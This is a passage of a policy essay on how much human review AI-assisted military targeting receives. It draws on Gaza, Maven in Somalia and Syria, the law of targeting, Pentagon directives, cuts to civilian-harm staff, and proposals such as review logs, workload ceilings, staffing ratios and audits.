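The growth in the number of targets is less disputed, since the military's own leaders have boasted of it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI-assisted system had produced 100 in a day. Sustained for a year, that would be 730 times the old rate. Kochavi also said that the directorate responsible had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 200 of them worked twelve hours a day, each of the 100 targets would get 24 person-hours. A military can therefore produce targets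 quickly and still have plenty of staff time for each one, if it has enough staff. Kochavi did not say how much staff time was spent on review.

### Somalia and Syria

Somalia is the only place where someone has compared civilian harm before and after Maven's algorithms arrived. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, relies on Manson's reporting to date their arrival at an airbase used by US special forces to December 2017. He used records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, and published the analysis jointly with The Intercept in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises his figures for the two years on either side of the algorithms' arrival. The last row is calculated from the first two.

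| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike. With so few strikes, a gap as wide as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear by chance in roughly one comparison out of four, even if the risk of a strike harming civilians had not changed.

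The rules for strikes had also loosened shortly before the algorithms arrived. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars of the time.

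The analysts in Somalia also soon stopped using the first algorithms, so AI may have played no part in many of the 153 strikes. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes involved AI. Shabibi accepts that this secrecy makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm from a large enough sample. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, is sound, but the figures don't show that AI increased it either.

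In October 2019 US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound, but Shabibi recounts that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

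The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which the commander might otherwise never have noticed. Computer vision could not determine who was in it or why they were driving past a raid at night, and by Barakat's account the commander got that wrong. Finding more vehicles is valuable because a missed fighter could kill soldiers on the ground, but people then have to assess each additional vehicle, in this case during a raid. How long the commander took, and whether anyone else looked at the vehicle first, is not public.

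### The figures no military publishes

No military appears to publish how long its reviewers spend on each recommendation or how many they reject. The Pentagon has released neither figure for Iran, nor has the Israeli military for Gaza. Outsiders have at least been able to count strikes and deaths in Somalia, but the US military now releases less information about them. US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 air strikes there in 2026 by 3 December, a faster pace than in the two years after Maven arrived. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

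A rejection rate alone would not show how well reviewers were checking recommendations. Reviewers who reject 1 percent may have excellent software or may be clicking "accept" without checking. To tell which, a military would have to investigate a sample of the strikes its reviewers approved and count how many were wrong. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

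Secrecy has some justification, because an enemy who knew which objects reviewers tend to reject could disguise launchers as those objects. Totals for a whole campaign would reveal much less. If Central Command disclosed that its staff had reviewed 20,000 recommendations in a month, rejected 3,000 and spent a median of six minutes on each, Iran would learn little it could use, and Congress could check the six minutes against the number of people on duty.

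## What law and US policy ask of the reviewer

Treaties, statutes and Pentagon directives describe the judgement people must exercise, but commanders decide how many people and how much time that takes. If Central Command disclosed that its reviewers spent a median of six minutes on each recommendation, none of those rules would settle whether six minutes was enough.

### "Everything feasible"

The main international rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not one.

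The treaty does not define "feasible". Britain and several other countries declared when they joined that it means what is practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore depends on the situation, including the time available. A unit under rocket fire may have a minute to identify the launcher, while planners who listed a building three weeks ago have had plenty of time to look for a recent picture.

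Better tools also raise the standard for reviewers, because they make more checks feasible. In 2003, officers in the air operations centre usually could not see the target a pilot described. An officer with MSS may be able to open drone video of a target like that in seconds, and would find it much harder to justify not looking.

#### Pleading a lack of time

A commander who has cut staff or raised the tempo might argue that a longer check was not feasible. The phrase "circumstances at the time" gives this argument some support. The law does not prescribe a staff size, and it applies equally to poor armies with hardly any analysts. Commanders also need analysts for other work, such as warning troops of an ambush.

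But Article 57 applies to planners as well as to the person who gives final approval, and planners choose how many targets to attack and often when. If a shortage they created excused them, a commander could escape the duty by removing the people who carry it out.

In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It called the duty high but not absolute. It said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, but have some discretion over which resources to use. In 2004, a claims commission ruled on Eritrean air raids that had hit a school and its neighbourhood in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. It accepted that the law does not require the impossible and that Eritrea's crews lacked experience, but still held Eritrea liable for not taking all feasible precautions.

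Neither case was about staff cuts, so the question remains open. The excuse is probably weakest for a building that has been on a target list for months and strongest for a launcher about to fire. Cuts made in Washington years earlier are the hardest to judge, because the officials who made them were not planning any particular attack.

Even a clear failure may go unpunished. The NATO committee also examined the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. It advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders responsible, because the aircrew had received the wrong target and another agency had given the leaders wrong information. When several offices share the checking, each can plausibly say that it relied on another.

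#### The US position

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Iran did not ratify it either, and Israel never signed it, so it did not bind any of the three main parties to the 2026 war. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments regard the duty to verify targets as customary law, which binds every country.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions. Since a 2023 revision, commanders have had to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. However, the manual lets a commander treat a precaution as infeasible if it would endanger the mission or the commander's own forces. A commander who believes that winning depends on speed could use this exception to justify many short checks.

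### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires any weapon with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

This differs from requiring a human in the loop, which usually means a person selects or approves each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon divides weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous ones. Only semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to having a human in the loop. With the others, people may exercise judgement earlier, for example by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

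A person can also be in the loop without exercising any judgement. The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was in the loop for every target. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the text gives no way to tell whether that level of judgement was enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the 2012 version.

#### Decision-support systems

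The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". MSS recommends targets and passes on orders, but a person decides and a separate launcher fires, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover MSS.

A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank them. MSS does both and also sends targets to the artillery's fire-control system, so the software and launcher together might count as one weapon. But this argument weakens the further the software is from the launcher, and it would be difficult to apply to a language model that helps an analyst search old reports.

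According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Section 1524 of the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive to include AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force.

#### Whether the 2023 version still applies

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* reported that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a more limited change, in which Hegseth's order of 9 January made vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. Liang still treats the requirement as established policy in mid-2026, so it seems to have survived the memo.

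The directive may not remain in force much longer. On 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress's approval.

Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. Congress has had trouble checking such assurances. In *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, NOTUS reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always takes part in approving strikes, and that he was not looking for that detail.

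### The reviewers outside the cell

A small targeting cell depends on specialists elsewhere in the military, including lawyers and the analysts who estimate civilian harm. It also depends on civilian-harm staff, who help commanders understand where civilians are and how they live, and who investigate what went wrong after a strike. These staff may never see a particular target, but without them a reviewer is more likely to work from incomplete information.

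#### Civilian-harm staff

In 2022, the Pentagon launched its plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress later required it by law to keep a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that requirement. A year later, its inspector general found that officials had begun to shut the programme down anyway. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Army Times, 2026) reports that meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other jobs, and some funding had ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires.

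The total number of jobs lost is less certain. Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026) reports that about two dozen remain, which would be a cut of roughly 88 percent. This is a minor outlet, and the figure needs better confirmation. The inspector general's findings, as Army Times reports them, support the claim that staffing fell but include no head count for the whole programme or for the teams at individual commands.

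Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that some of the disruption came from restructuring, and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the civilian-protection programme seemed to be "gutted". Hegseth's public statements suggest another motive. Common Dreams reports that he advocates "maximum lethality" and has disparaged "stupid rules of engagement" meant to limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that some senior officers had advised him to keep the programme.

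None of these explanations is that AI had made the staff unnecessary, but the Pentagon did introduce software as people left. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. If 24 people had to do the work of 200, each would need to work more than eight times as fast. An assistant might speed up summarising reports that much, but probably not finding witnesses or working out why a strike hit the wrong building. Without the old records, the remaining staff will also find it harder to notice repeated mistakes.

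Some of the jobs may return. In August, Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026) relayed a report in The Atlantic that the Pentagon was moving towards restoring up to half of the roles Hegseth had cut. If those are the same jobs, and Direct Message News is right about the numbers, restoring half would bring the staff to about 112. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of the civilian-protection group it had co-founded, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

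#### Military lawyers and testers

In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who would give sound advice and not act as roadblocks. That September, the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges. Military lawyers do many jobs, so the figure does not show how many targeting advisers any headquarters lost. The dismissals could affect review even if the number of lawyers stayed the same, because a legal adviser who fears for their job may be less willing to object to a strike.

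The Pentagon may also have fewer people to test the software. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds. The Senate's defence bill would have the same office check that AI systems work in realistic conditions. The office's results would help reviewers decide how far to trust a detector.

### The September hearing

Oliverio reported that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned of AI targeting that moves faster than people can authenticate. The date and subject make it almost certain that this was the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but does not write legislation.

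The five witnesses were:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston

The list includes nobody from Central Command or Palantir, whose representatives could have been asked how long a check takes. In its notice, the commission specifically mentions decision-support systems and says experts disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. It also added Yuval Abraham's article on Lavender, with its claim of 20-second checks, to the hearing's record.

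Authenticating a target means establishing that the information behind it is genuine and current, which is closer to review than to approval. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians.

### The defence bill

The annual defence bill is the most likely route to a binding US rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation told the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, which draft the bill, that federal law does not clearly require human control when AI-enabled weapons select and attack people (*NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

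The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 goes further than Directive 3000.09. Just Security reports that Section 1647 covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would need to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes understanding the operational context and being able to intervene or stop the use of force. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers that require different levels of judgement, and teach operators to question and override the software's output. According to Liang, the Senate text also requires records of the data and logic behind target selection.

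These provisions would help reviewers, but they mostly concern what a person is able to do, and an operator who is able to override a system may still not have time to do so. Just Security, which reviewed the Senate bills behind the text, notes that they don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs, and that few of them require reports on failures caused by overreliance on the software.

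The House's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. The two chambers must agree on a single text, and compromise bills typically pass in December or January.

A separate House bill comes closer to setting a minimum amount of review. According to Axios, it would require for five years that AI-generated targets be verified against a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defence. The bill sets no minimum time for this check, but consulting another source takes time. If each check took ten minutes, a thousand targets would need 167 person-hours, or about 14 people each working a twelve-hour shift.

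The drafters would need to define "non-AI source" carefully. A commander could have complied with the rule by checking the school in Minab against its outdated entry in the target database, which staff maintained largely by hand. Requiring an independent and recent source would be more useful.

### Proposals for minimum review capacity

#### Logging time and rejections

A headquarters could record how long each reviewer has a case open, which evidence they look at and how often they reject a recommendation. This would probably take little extra work if the software already tags its data, and it would provide the information needed to set any other limit.

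Logs are easy to game. A reviewer who knows that a review should take six minutes can leave the file open that long without reading it. If commanders expect a certain rejection rate, reviewers may reject good targets to reach it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes the broader objection that traceability is not accountability, because even a perfect record of a bad decision does not make anyone answer for it. This is a good reason not to rely on logs alone, but investigators will find it hard to hold anyone responsible without a record of who checked what.

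#### A ceiling on decisions

Medicine has a precedent for limiting how many cases one person may check. US rules allow a laboratory worker to screen at most 100 cervical smear slides a day, over at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Regulators introduced the limit after reports that overworked staff were missing cancers.

In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said that US forces using MSS had struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or 500 a day. If a military allowed ten minutes for each full check, one reviewer could do 72 in a twelve-hour shift. Seven reviewers could then check each day's targets once, and fourteen could check them twice.

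The real number would be higher because staff also spend time rejecting targets. If they dismissed nine candidates for every one they struck, and each dismissal took ten seconds, one extra reviewer would be enough for the single check. If every candidate needed the full ten minutes, the headquarters would need 70 reviewers. The number of reviewers needed under a ceiling therefore depends heavily on how many candidates are easy to dismiss, which could be measured from the logs.

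A ceiling also ignores differences between cases. A reviewer might need thirty seconds for a tank firing in open desert and an hour for a workshop beside a clinic, so any single limit would be too strict for the tank or too loose for the workshop. A limit on average workload would work better than a fixed time for every case.

#### Staffing ratios

A ratio could require a certain number of qualified reviewers for each hundred targets a day. This would prevent a headquarters from using all the time its software saves to process more targets. Officials announcing a staff cut would also have to say how many reviewers remain.

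Commands could meet the ratio only on paper, by counting people who do other jobs, as the usual 2003 figure apparently does, or by giving clerks an eight-hour course and calling them reviewers. A useful ratio would have separate numbers for lawyers, imagery analysts and people certified to estimate civilian harm, and would count only those on duty and free to check targets.

#### Audits of accepted recommendations

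Auditors could re-examine a random sample of the targets reviewers accepted. The smear rules similarly require a supervisor to recheck at least 10 percent of the slides that staff classify as negative.

A small audit can find errors even when they are rare. If 2 percent of accepted targets were wrong, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong target. At four hours per target, the audit would take 600 person-hours, so 24 people could finish it in three working days.

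An audit after a strike comes too late for the people killed, and investigators may be unable to reach the site. Auditing some approved targets before the strike would avoid both problems when there is time. The auditors should also be independent, because a command has a reason to find few mistakes in its own strikes. The civilian-harm staff whom the Pentagon cut would have been well suited to this work.

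#### Slower release near civilians

A commander could require a second reviewer or a fixed delay before a strike on a dynamic target near civilians, unless the target is about to attack. This would reserve the extra time for strikes where a mistake could do the most harm.

The strongest objection to a rule requiring delay is that some targets would escape. An enemy who learned of the rule could also park launchers beside apartment blocks to gain a few more minutes, endangering more civilians. Existing protections create that incentive too, but a predictable delay could strengthen it. However, a delay long enough to question the intelligence would have sacrificed very little in the fifty failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003.

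The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, has published five draft procedures for AI targeting that individual units could adopt. It would be sensible to try rules like these in a few units and see what burdens they impose before a government makes them compulsory.

### The case for leaving commanders free

Military critics object that fixed limits help the side that does not observe them. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, and said the US military is not doing so. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' concern about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators the United States must "stay ahead" and mentioned targeting cycles as an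 example.

This is a serious argument when both sides are hunting each other's launchers. If an enemy can fire and move within four minutes, and a check must take ten, the launcher will always be gone before the strike. Its next salvo may kill soldiers or civilians whom a faster strike would have saved. A limit written in peacetime could also become impossible to meet if an attack on the headquarters kills half the reviewers. Missile defence therefore needs an exemption, and any rule for fleeting targets needs an emergency override.

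The argument for speed is much weaker for buildings, because a building will still be there after a ten-minute check, however fast the enemy's software is. Faster review also helps only if review is what delays strikes. A force may instead be waiting for aircraft or missiles, in which case longer checks would not delay its strikes.

A ceiling on the number of targets per reviewer also does not limit how fast a whole force can strike. A commander who wants to attack twice as many targets can bring in twice as many reviewers, some of them at distant bases. But trained reviewers are scarce, and training more takes time. A military that expects to fight at high speed would therefore have to train them in peacetime and keep them, even when its software makes them look unnecessary.

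Commanders could keep the power to exceed a limit if they had to record the reason and explain it afterwards. Frequent overrides might mean the limit was too strict or the headquarters had too few reviewers, and an audit of the strikes could help show which.
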